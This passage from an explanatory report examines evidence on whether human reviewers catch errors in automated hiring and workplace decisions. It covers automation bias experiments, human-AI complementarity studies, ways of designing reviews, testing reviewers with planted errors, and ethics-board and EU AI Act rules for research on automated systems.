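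Even this weak influence changed whom professionals chose. Working alone, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair version and became a preference for men with the generic version. The generic version also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

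Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour they observed as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, and explicitly not as automation bias. This seems to contradict the American experiment, but the tasks may explain the difference. In the American experiment, the serious candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little besides the advice on which to base a choice. The European professionals could see differences in age, education, income and interview score, and had firm preferences about them. People may follow software when they have no view of their own and overrule it when they do, whether or not their view is sound. This is only a guess, since the studies also differed in pay, country and type of participant.

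Neither group filtered out the discrimination, but the two patterns would cause an employer different problems. Reviewers like the Americans would let the software's mistakes through, so their *c* would be low. Reviewers like the Europeans might catch more of the mistakes, but their *s* would be high.

### A hundred older experiments, and stronger models

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better.

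The combinations of people and AI generally did better than people alone, but they did not beat the stronger of the two partners. An employer may therefore see an improvement if it adds software to help its recruiters, but may not if it adds a recruiter to check good software. Some commentators have wrongly taken the findings to mean that people and AI together do worse than either would separately.

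The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, the kind that most staffing software supports. The combination tended to beat both people and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it, but adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better. These experiments are dated because nearly all the systems in them are far weaker than current ones. But stronger software does not obviously help the case for review, because it leaves fewer tasks in which an unaided person does better.

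Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used recent models and separated the errors people fix from the correct answers they spoil. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a factual claim was true or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters worked unaided, some chose from up to three answers suggested by Anthropic's Sonnet, and some worked through the question in steps that Google's Gemini had partly filled in. The majority answer among the three raters for each question counted as the human answer.

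The table applies the formula to the published results, treating the human answer as final.

| How people worked | Model alone | Model's errors that people got right (*c*) | Model's correct answers that people got wrong (*s*) | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 65.3% | 36.7% | 23.7% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's suggestions | 65.3% | 20.6% | 16.4% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 63.4% | 36.2% | 22.4% | 62.5% |
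| With Gemini's steps | 63.4% | 21.8% | 10.9% | 64.5% |

People who saw a model's work changed fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones, but they also corrected far fewer of its errors. Only the combination of people and Gemini was more accurate than the model alone, and by just one percentage point or so.

The researchers shuffled Sonnet's suggestions and hid its confidence levels to discourage raters from agreeing with it blindly, but this made little difference. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another.

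The participants were online raters judging AI outputs, so the results may not apply to personnel officers. The researchers compared aided and unaided raters, but their design can't prove that the help caused the difference. They also chose questions that were hard for models. Because the model was wrong about a third of the time, people needed to catch errors at only about twice the rate at which they spoiled correct answers to match the model's accuracy, and most of the arrangements still failed. On easier questions people would presumably spoil fewer correct answers, but they would also have far fewer errors to correct.

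More hopefully, people and models made different mistakes. If someone could always tell whether to trust the raters or Sonnet, accuracy would rise to 78.0%. People's errors overlapped less with either model's than the two models' errors did with each other, so a person may be a better second opinion than another AI system. However, Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing between the human and model answers, and on average even the best did slightly worse than always using the better source.

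Medicine provides an example of such differences improving decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Combining diagnoses from several doctors and several AI models was more accurate than using doctors or AI alone, because their different errors tended to cancel out. Combining separate diagnoses preserves the doctors' independence, but a reviewer may lose that independence on seeing the machine's answer, as when a recruiter looks at a red label and confirms it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that in hospitals, a second reader makes patients safer only if that reader does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

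### Letting AI interview and people decide

The most encouraging evidence from a real workplace comes from an experiment that divided the work differently. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed a first screening were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. All of them also took a standardised test, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to make an offer.

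Of the applicants whom the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those whom people interviewed, a relative increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month, so the additional offers did not just go to people who quickly left. The people hired were also no less productive, according to a later version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026).

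The AI interviews covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. The share of surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI. But 5% of applicants interviewed by the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one led by a person.

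The experiment covers one company, one country and one kind of job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the main comparison uses the 53,660 applications randomly assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company after the study ended, but the researchers had registered their plans in advance and the company had no part in the analysis.

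People made the decisions in every group, so the experiment cannot show whether they decided better than software would have. It does show that AI can collect information for a human decision without making the outcome worse, and perhaps while improving it. The recruiters had an interview and a separate test score to weigh, rather than a verdict to approve. When the AI had conducted the interview, they gave it less weight and the language test more, which suggests that they were still thinking about the evidence.

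Human decisions at the end of a process also do nothing for people who drop out earlier. *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) reports two field experiments in which recruiters received reports from AI interviews that took 30 to 40 minutes. Only about a quarter of invited applicants completed the interviews, so recruiters could learn nothing about the rest from the reports, however carefully they read them.

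### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and argued that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use at all, because officials and the public wrongly assume that the reviewer will catch the problems. In his view, having a reviewer also lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

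The second flaw is more important. Suppose the retail chain's personality test does not predict who will be a good trainee. A recruiter who reads all 340 rejected applications may reinstate a few strong candidates, but the chain is still sorting people by something irrelevant. If a regulator asks whether the process is safe, the chain can point to the recruiter, and the regulator may never ask whether the test measures anything useful.

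Green wants institutions to answer that question first. Under his proposal, a government agency would have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate and that evidence supports its planned human oversight. The public would then have to be able to examine and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could start. An agency that planned to rely on reviewers would need evidence that such reviewers catch mistakes in practice, and most of the experiments above offer little.

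Green wrote mainly about governments, but an article he co-wrote, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), extends the criticism to companies and argues that even "meaningful" human involvement is no antidote. This directly challenges the British and European approach, which treats meaningful involvement as the main dividing line. Green's remedy is harder to apply to private employers, which have no electorate to approve their hiring software, but his demand for evidence still applies. An employer could fairly be expected to show that its test predicts performance, and that its reviewers improve on the results, before relying on either.

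### What can be said for reviewers

Defenders of human review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure, because a reviewer's main value lies in stopping rare but gross errors. Software might confuse two employees with the same name, or recommend dismissing someone for absence while she was in hospital. Suppose that 5 of the original 100 errors in the recruiter example were gross, and that the recruiter caught 4 of them among the 20 she corrected, while spoiling 45 other decisions. If a gross error does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, she has prevented 96 units of harm (4 × 20, plus 16 ordinary errors) and caused 45, so her review has made people better off despite lowering accuracy. With these error counts, she does more good than harm as long as a gross error is more than 7.25 times as bad as an ordinary one.

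In the University of Washington experiment, however, people did not reliably avoid even a gross error. In 345 of the 2,300 tasks, or 15%, they chose the candidate whose CV was for a different job, although the software never recommended him. The researchers excluded those tasks from their analysis as lapses of attention, but an employer cannot exclude such lapses from its real decisions. Better-paid reviewers with more time might do better. The argument that reviewers stop the worst mistakes is convincing only where someone has checked that they do.

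Another reply is that laboratory tasks lack the stakes and context of real decisions. The point about context is strong, because Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their software only the information the professionals also had. This made the comparison clean but removed the main advantage a human reviewer can have. The personnel officer in Fresno could ask the worker what happened and learn about the jammed conveyor, whereas participants in these experiments could not ask applicants anything. The professionals thought their strength lay in judging a candidate's particular situation, and some doubted that the experiment's applicant profiles and grades were realistic.

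The point about stakes is weaker, because real work adds pressure to agree as well as reasons to be careful. People do disagree with software outside the laboratory. Jabarian and Henkel cite two studies in which judges frequently departed from algorithmic recommendations. But those overrides improved decisions only if the judges were right more often than the algorithm in those cases, which cannot be determined from the override rate.

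Human review may also be worth having for reasons besides accuracy. *Better together: human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside preventing discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, whose participants copied the software closely, still do not want to remove people from hiring, because people are flexible and can answer for what they decide. A courier about to lose his account may reasonably want to explain himself to someone who can understand him, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. That is a good reason to require a conversation with him before the account closes, but it does not justify paying a recruiter to click "reject all red", because she hears from none of the 340 applicants.

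## What does a reviewer need in order to overrule the machine?

To correct a wrong output, a reviewer has to notice the error, work out the right answer and be able to change the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists similar conditions, including that the error has to be detectable. The recruiter who clicks "reject all red" can intervene, but she can't tell from a red label alone whether it is a mistake. An employer that wants reviewers to find mistakes has to give them training, time, information from outside the system, explanations they can check, authority to disagree without penalty, and a way to stop the system.

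### Twelve assumptions that can fail

The EDPS paper on human oversight examines twelve assumptions that organisations make about software and the people who supervise it.

| Assumption | Why it can be wrong |
|---|---|
| The system will work under the conditions its designers expected | Real conditions vary more than designers foresee |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It may not recognise them, or may have no way to hand them over |
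| Its output does not influence the reviewer | A suggestion shapes which options the reviewer considers |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | The person may accept the output because a machine produced it |
| The reviewer has the authority to disagree | She may fear the consequences or feel unqualified |
| People and machines work better together | Slow people and inflexible software can combine their weaknesses |
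| The reviewer has the means to override | The screen may hide what she needs or make it hard to intervene |
| Explanations improve oversight | A neat explanation can make a wrong output more convincing |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many defects are too subtle for a reviewer to see |
| Reviewers know what to do | Nobody may have told them when to step in |
| Reviewers are able to do it | People are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine |
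| Reviewers have the right intentions | Their targets may reward speed over accuracy |

The EDPS illustrates these assumptions with real cases, many of them from medicine, transport and policing. The cases show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often, so the list is most useful to an employer as a set of questions about its own process.

The recommended measures cover the employer, the software and the choice of reviewer. The EDPS also wants outside audits, feedback from the people affected, and what the researcher Johann Laux calls "institutionalised distrust". Under Laux's approach, an organisation plans for biased or careless reviewers by justifying the system in writing, rotating the people who supervise it, and disclosing their test results.

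### Authority and training

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were officially allowed to change the category. But according to the EDPS, they had too much work and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff had the power to stop automated welfare debt notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many processed them without a proper review.

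An employer can create the same pressure without prohibiting anything. Suppose that three reviewers share 2,000 automated rejections a day, or about 667 each. To finish on time, they can spend 38 seconds on each case, so an override that takes five minutes to justify uses the time needed for about eight approvals. If a reviewer's manager judges her on the number of cases she completes, she will learn not to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career under such a target. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, also expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior managers.

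The EDPS recommends training in which reviewers see examples of the system's mistakes and practise responding to them. A recruiter, for example, might work through 20 applications that the software scored wrongly, such as one with a foreign qualification it did not recognise. The EDPS cites research in which seeing such mistakes reduced automation bias, which general advice to be careful does little to reduce.

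Reviewers also need to know which mistake is worse. If a recruiter reinstates an unsuitable applicant, the interviewer will probably notice, but if she confirms the rejection of a good applicant, nobody will look at that person again. It therefore makes sense to tell recruiters to reinstate applicants when in doubt, as long as the employer has room for the extra interviews.

### Outside information and explanations

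The scanner log in the Fresno example could not show that the conveyor had jammed, so a reviewer may need information from outside the system. British guidance does not require this. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) counts it as meaningful involvement when a personnel manager reviews clocking-in data and then warns an employee for lateness. That may satisfy the law, but the data would not show whether a supervisor had allowed the employee to come in late.

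Explanations are useful when the reviewer can verify them. A recruiter has nothing to look up if the explanation is "low adaptability", but if it is "no forklift licence found", she can check the CV, where the licence may appear under another name. An explanation she cannot verify may do harm. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

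Reviewers may do better when they see the evidence without the machine's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports tests of several ways to present a fact-checking assistant's work in cases where the AI was unsure. When raters saw only the evidence the assistant had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% in cases the AI had judged correctly and did not fall in cases it had judged wrongly (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). No other form of help improved accuracy in the first group without reducing it in the second. A hiring tool could similarly show recruiters the relevant passages of an application and leave out the score and the colour.

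*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also reports encouraging results from court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers who saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each legal requirement caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either the assistant alone or unaided reviewers. Legal requirements may suit this kind of help because a reviewer can check them against the documents in the file, which is not possible with a personality score.

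### A way to stop the system

Overriding one output doesn't correct the same fault in later ones. A recruiter who notices that the software gives low scores to everyone with a foreign degree needs to reach someone who can hold back that day's rejection emails. The ICO's toolkit suggests having a fallback, such as manual review, and agreeing in advance how long to use it while developers fix the problem.

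Reviewers need a realistic fallback if they stop the system. At three minutes per application, 2,000 applications take 100 hours, or a full day's work for more than 14 people. An employer with three reviewers cannot simply switch to manual review, but it can delay the rejections for a few days. It should also decide beforehand what will trigger a stop, for instance five wrong rejections among the first 50 checked, so that a junior recruiter doesn't have to argue for one while the emails are going out.

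### Thirty-eight seconds per case

Three reviewers who each work seven hours a day and share 2,000 rejections a day have about 38 seconds per case, if they take no breaks and spend no time writing up overrides. That is enough time to look at a score and skim a CV, but not to read a candidate's answers and consider whether the score is fair.

With three minutes per case, the same reviewers can read 420 of the 2,000 rejected applications, or 21%, so the employer has to choose which ones. Suppose that 100 of the rejections are wrong, and that 60 of those are among the 420 applicants closest to the pass mark. Suppose also that reviewers catch half of the errors they see when they have three minutes per case, but only 15% when they have 38 seconds. These numbers are invented to show how the plans differ.

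| Plan | Wrong rejections that reviewers see | Wrong rejections corrected | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000, at 38 seconds each | 100 | 15 | 85 of every kind, mostly the less obvious ones |
| The 420 closest to the pass mark | 60 | 30 | 70, including all 40 with very low scores |
| A random 420 | About 21 | About 10 | About 90 of every kind |

Reviewing the borderline cases corrects the most errors, but it misses applicants whom the software wrongly rejected with high confidence, such as someone whose CV it could not read. Reviewing a random sample corrects few errors, but it shows the employer how common each kind of error is, including errors far from the pass mark. A sensible compromise would be to read about 320 borderline cases and 100 random ones.

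People who supervise software sometimes work out for themselves which cases to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants overseeing an AI that graded students' tests began by regrading every test themselves. They then proposed focusing on important cases, including tests given no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. A review limited to borderline cases would miss those tests.

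Reviewers should preferably judge borderline cases before seeing the software's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw its suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Whichever 420 cases the employer chooses, no person has considered the other 1,580. This is why the ICO says in its draft guidance that occasional spot checks are not enough, so the employer would have to treat those rejections as solely automated. The EDPS says that organisations usually check samples after the decisions have taken effect. An employer could check them beforehand by holding all the rejection emails until reviewers have finished the day's sample.

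### Five ways to arrange a review

A reviewer can **judge the case before seeing the score**. The EDPS recommends considering this when time allows, and there is some indirect support for it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 participants had first given an answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, that would mean a 37% chance instead. People with a firm view are apparently harder to sway, but a firm view can be wrong, and the analysis did not include a group that saw the AI's answer first. The method also takes time, because the reviewer has to read every file properly.

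How much a second independent reviewer helps depends on whether the two miss different errors. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, at least one of them will notice 84%. If both must agree to reverse a decision, they will correct only 36%. Letting either reverse it alone keeps the 84%, but nearly doubles the number of correct decisions they wrongly reverse. Either way, they can cover only half as many cases as they could working separately. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, summarise earlier experiments on searching for rare targets and find mixed results for a second reader.

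The second reviewer should not know what the first one decided. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in some firearms cases at Houston's crime laboratory, the second examiner cannot see the first one's notes or conclusions, and a manager compares the two results before the examiners discuss them.

Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons has the best experimental support. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 university students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of which were deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a brief reason accepted 41%, without rejecting more of the sound ones.

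Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding", and some students repeated the same phrase for every flawed suggestion. Giving reasons also took more time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time per suggestion was about 37 seconds with the requirement and 15 seconds without it. A job application takes much longer to assess than a suggestion about a short proposal, so reviewers with 38 seconds per case could not give reasons in that time.

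The improvement would also be too small if the software were fairly accurate. The students who wrote reasons rejected 59% of the flawed suggestions and 14% of the sound ones. If reviewers did the same with 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, they would correct 59 errors and introduce 126. The comparison is rough, because a student may reasonably reject a sound suggestion. An employer that requires reasons should require them whether reviewers agree or disagree with the software, because requiring them only for disagreement would make it easier to agree.

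**Delayed effect** means that the employer announces a decision but waits before carrying it out. If the Fresno worker had two days to respond to a proposed dismissal, she could mention the conveyor while she still had her job. The case for this is practical and does not rest on experiments. Delayed effect differs from making the reviewer wait before clicking, which did not stop people from missing rare targets in the research that Becker and colleagues summarise.

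**Review on appeal only** gives each case the most time. If 40 of the 2,000 rejected applicants appeal, the three reviewers have half an hour for each. The ICO's draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says reviewers should have all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the applicant. But review on appeal does nothing for people who do not appeal, and the employer normally has a month to respond, which may be too late for someone seeking a job. The ICO also advises employers to track how often appeals succeed, since frequent reversals may point to a fault in the software.

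Dismissals and account closures are few and serious enough to justify having a reviewer form their own judgment first, look for outside evidence and hear from the worker before anything takes effect. This would take too long for thousands of job applications, so reviewers' time is probably best spent on a mixture of borderline and randomly chosen cases.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

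The override rate cannot show whether reviewers are catching the software's mistakes. Suppose they change 10 of 2,000 outputs. If the software made 10 mistakes, they may have caught all of them, but if it made 200, they caught at most 5%. In Spain, outside auditors of a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement.

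*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a more helpful standard, namely whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Measuring this requires cases with known answers. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes slipping deliberate mistakes into AI advice to see whether users notice, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails.

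Suppose an employer plants 50 wrong rejections among the real ones and its reviewers catch 30. Their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 73%, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Results for individuals are much less certain: a reviewer who catches 10 of 17 could have a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 78%. The employer should therefore not use such a test to rank or discipline reviewers.

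The catch rate also helps estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If the same reviewers corrected 30 real errors during the test, there were probably about 50 in total, and they missed about 20. Given the interval, they could have missed from about 11 to 35. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

The employer also needs to include correct outputs in the test, because reviewers who reverse everything would catch every error. Suppose reviewers wrongly reverse 5 of 50 correct outputs, or 10%. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, they add more errors than they remove when they wrongly reverse more than 6.7% of correct outputs. These reviewers may therefore be making decisions worse, but the test is too small to be sure, because the 95% confidence interval for their rate of wrong reversals runs from about 4%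 to 21%.

### Keeping planted cases away from real people

Houston's crime laboratory has done this kind of testing on a large scale. Hundl and colleagues report that a quality team separate from the analysts submitted 973 fake cases between 2015 and 2018. The analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests. The secrecy matters because people may be more careful when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on announced ones.

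The quality team also took care to keep the fake evidence out of real investigations. It used invented names and registered test fingerprints under aliases in the local database only. The laboratory compares unknown DNA profiles with an internal list before they can enter the national database.

An employer can do something similar with fictional job applicants. Nobody is harmed if a reviewer lets a fictional applicant's rejection stand. If she reinstates the applicant, someone outside the review team has to remove the application before it takes up an interview place. The employer should also keep these test cases out of bias audits and the data it uses to retrain the software.

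Reviews of dismissals are harder to test because a warehouse manager would probably notice an invented worker, and a false entry in a real worker's record could get that person fired. Hunter and colleagues advise using a separate training environment when the risks are too great, even though people may behave differently there. For dismissals, this environment could use old cases with the names removed. They also recommend explaining the test to reviewers afterwards, starting with mild warnings for those who fail, and watching for lower morale and for people who begin to distrust good advice. Their paper is a proposal and contains no evidence that the drills improve decisions.

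Some evidence comes from simpler tasks. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the real trials. The students missed fewer real Ts when the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback. In one version, most or all of the extra trials contained a T, and in another, half did. Later experiments found that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Planting cases of mistaken identity may therefore do little to help recruiters notice an unfair score.

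Airports use the same idea. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage, so that screeners see more threats and learn whether they caught them.

Copying the students' ratio of one extra trial to five real ones would add 400 cases to the daily 2,000 and cut the time for each from 38 seconds to less than 32. Fifty test cases a month would take only two and a half hours to review at three minutes each, plus the time to write them. Fifty cases are enough to measure the reviewers' performance, but probably too few to keep them alert.

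*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that testing whether oversight works takes considerable expertise, unlike completing a simple checklist. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has had training and has an override button, but not that she notices mistakes. Planting errors in test cases can show whether she does, but only where people agree on the right answer. An employer can easily write a test application in which the software has overlooked a required licence, but may struggle to write one in which a score of "adaptability: 42" is clearly wrong. If the employer cannot write such a case, its reviewers have little chance of recognising one in their daily work.

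## How do ethics boards review automated systems in research?

An ethics board can stop a study before anyone takes part, but only if the law or an institution requires researchers to submit the study for review. Many experiments with automated systems are never submitted.

Suppose researchers at an American university hospital want to help its night-shift staff sleep better. Their chatbot delivers one of two six-week treatment programmes for insomnia, A or B. Software chooses the programme for each new participant and increasingly favours whichever has worked better so far. The researchers have a federal grant and hope to enrol 200 nurses, porters and cleaners.

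### Which studies need approval?

The Common Rule generally applies only to studies that a federal department conducts or supports. The work must also be research aimed at generalizable knowledge and must involve human subjects. The insomnia trial meets all three conditions, but a small change in its purpose, data or funding could put it outside the board's authority.

If the hospital used the same chatbot only to improve its own staff's sleep, it would probably be doing quality improvement rather than research, though a nurse using the chatbot would face the same risks either way. According to the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) from the MRCT Center, a group at a Harvard teaching hospital, such local projects are not usually research unless the people running them intend to apply the lessons more widely.

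Some developers argue that collecting data only to train or test an algorithm is not research, because they are making a tool rather than seeking knowledge. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the US Department of Health and Human Services, accepts this argument only for an algorithm that nobody will use beyond the original data (*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, 2022). If the developers want to use the tool on other people, SACHRP thinks they should face the same oversight as someone developing a diagnostic test.

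Anyone who uses the chatbot as part of the study is a human subject, because the researchers obtain data by interacting with that person. If the team trains the chatbot on old therapy transcripts, the patients are human subjects too if the team can readily tell who they were, but usually not if someone has removed their names and other identifying details.

Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rules. One exemption covers existing information that is publicly available, or that researchers record in a way that does not readily reveal who it is about. Another covers "benign behavioral interventions", which must be harmless, painless, unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and brief, so six weeks of treatment for a medical condition would almost certainly not qualify.

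| Project | Likely position under the Common Rule |
|---|---|
| A federally funded trial of the insomnia chatbot | A board must approve it first |
| The hospital uses the chatbot only to improve its own staff's sleep | Usually no review |
| Federally funded researchers train the chatbot on transcripts without identifying details | Usually no review, or an exemption |
| A sleep-app company compares two versions on its customers, with its own money | No review, unless another law requires it |

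### Facebook's experiment on its users

Facebook's study of emotional contagion is the best-known experiment of the last kind. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some emotional posts from some users' news feeds to see whether this changed what those users posted. The study covered 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words, and the same pattern held for negative posts and words. The largest difference was about one word in a thousand.

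Adam Kramer of Facebook and two university researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014. They treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided its ethics board did not need to review the experiment because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal's editors said the study might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. They also acknowledged that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule.

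Some bioethicists defended the experiment, arguing that Facebook changes its feed all the time and that users would have had less reason to complain if it had made the same change for everyone without measuring the effect. That is a fair criticism of the inconsistent rules, but a weak argument against review. A board could have asked Facebook to exclude children and to tell users afterwards, and neither step would have spoiled the experiment. Facebook later set up its own review process, though internal reviewers depend on the company whose experiments they judge.

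A few laws cover more research than the Common Rule does. Maryland, for instance, applies the rule's requirements to research on people in the state regardless of who funds it. Two law professors argued in 2014 that Facebook had broken the Maryland law.

### Studies that comply without protecting people

SACHRP, a US federal advisory committee, concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. The exemptions from board review date from before researchers routinely combined large datasets, and combining them can identify people even when none of the datasets contains names. Patients also have little choice about supplying the data, since hospitals collect their records as a condition of treatment. The committee expected that most AI studies on existing data that do reach a board would count as minimal risk, and that boards would probably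 waive consent.

SACHRP was also worried about harm to groups. If the therapists in the old transcripts took cleaners' complaints less seriously than doctors', a chatbot trained on those transcripts might give cleaners everywhere worse advice, even though none of them took part in the study. A board may count the benefits to society of the knowledge a study produces, but most boards read the rules as forbidding them to count long-range harm from using that knowledge. SACHRP objected to this imbalance. The usual defence of the restriction is that boards could otherwise block research because they dislike its political implications. The committee preferred federal action, partly because separate decisions by each institution would protect some communities better than others.

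These are recommendations, and SACHRP (2022) describes its documents as advisory and not official HHS policy. Institutions can still act without a change in federal policy. In August 2025 the University of Washington began to interpret "human subject" more widely, so its board now reviews some AI studies on de-identified data that previously needed no review. The guidance covers studies led by medical school researchers that recruit the university's patients or use its medical data. The change adds paperwork for studies that may never identify anyone, but it lets the board assess the risk that they will.

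### When the software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for testing medical devices on people, which apply even to studies without federal money. According to UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*, whether software is a device depends on whether it has a medical purpose, not on whether it uses AI or what the researchers call it. A chatbot that gives healthy students tips on sleep habits may be a "general wellness" product. The hospital's chatbot treats insomnia, so it is probably a device.

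The researchers then have to say how risky their study is. The FDA must approve a study of a significant-risk device before it begins. If the researchers consider the device a nonsignificant risk, the ethics board decides whether they are right. UMass Lowell warns researchers not to justify that classification merely by calling the study "minimal risk", because device status is decided separately from the Common Rule's review categories.

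Whether software that advises doctors counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a human can check its recommendations. To fall outside the definition, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A program that gives a doctor only a red label would fail the last condition.

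### Testing unfinished systems on people in Europe

In the EU, the AI Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. It also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A university can therefore train a hiring model on old applications without following the Act, but a vendor that tests its unfinished model on real job applicants must follow it.

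Those tests come under the EU AI Act's *Article 60*, which covers high-risk systems, including the ones that employers use to select and manage staff. Outside a "sandbox" (a test programme that a regulator supervises), a vendor may run such a test only if it meets conditions that include the following:

- the national market surveillance authority has approved the test and a written plan for it;
- participants have given informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement;
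- the test lasts no more than six months, which the vendor can extend by another six after notifying the authority;
- people with suitable qualifications, training and authority oversee it;
- somebody can effectively reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

Participants may leave the test at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and may ask the vendor to delete their data. After a serious incident, the vendor must immediately reduce the danger or suspend the test. The vendor is also liable for damage under ordinary EU and national rules.

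The EU AI Act's *Article 61* lists what participants must learn before they consent to a test, including its purpose and expected length, any inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They must receive a dated copy of their consent.

These conditions would have changed the retail chain's process considerably if its personality tool had still been a prototype. Each of the 400 applicants could have refused the test, so the chain would have needed another way to assess those who did. Reversing a rejection is no use once the trainee places are filled, so the safest course would have been to delay the rejections, or keep some places open, until applicants had had time to object.

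The approval may be weaker than an ethics board's, because the vendor can treat the test as approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. Article 60 leaves in place any ethics review that EU or national law already requires, but it does not create one for companies that have none.

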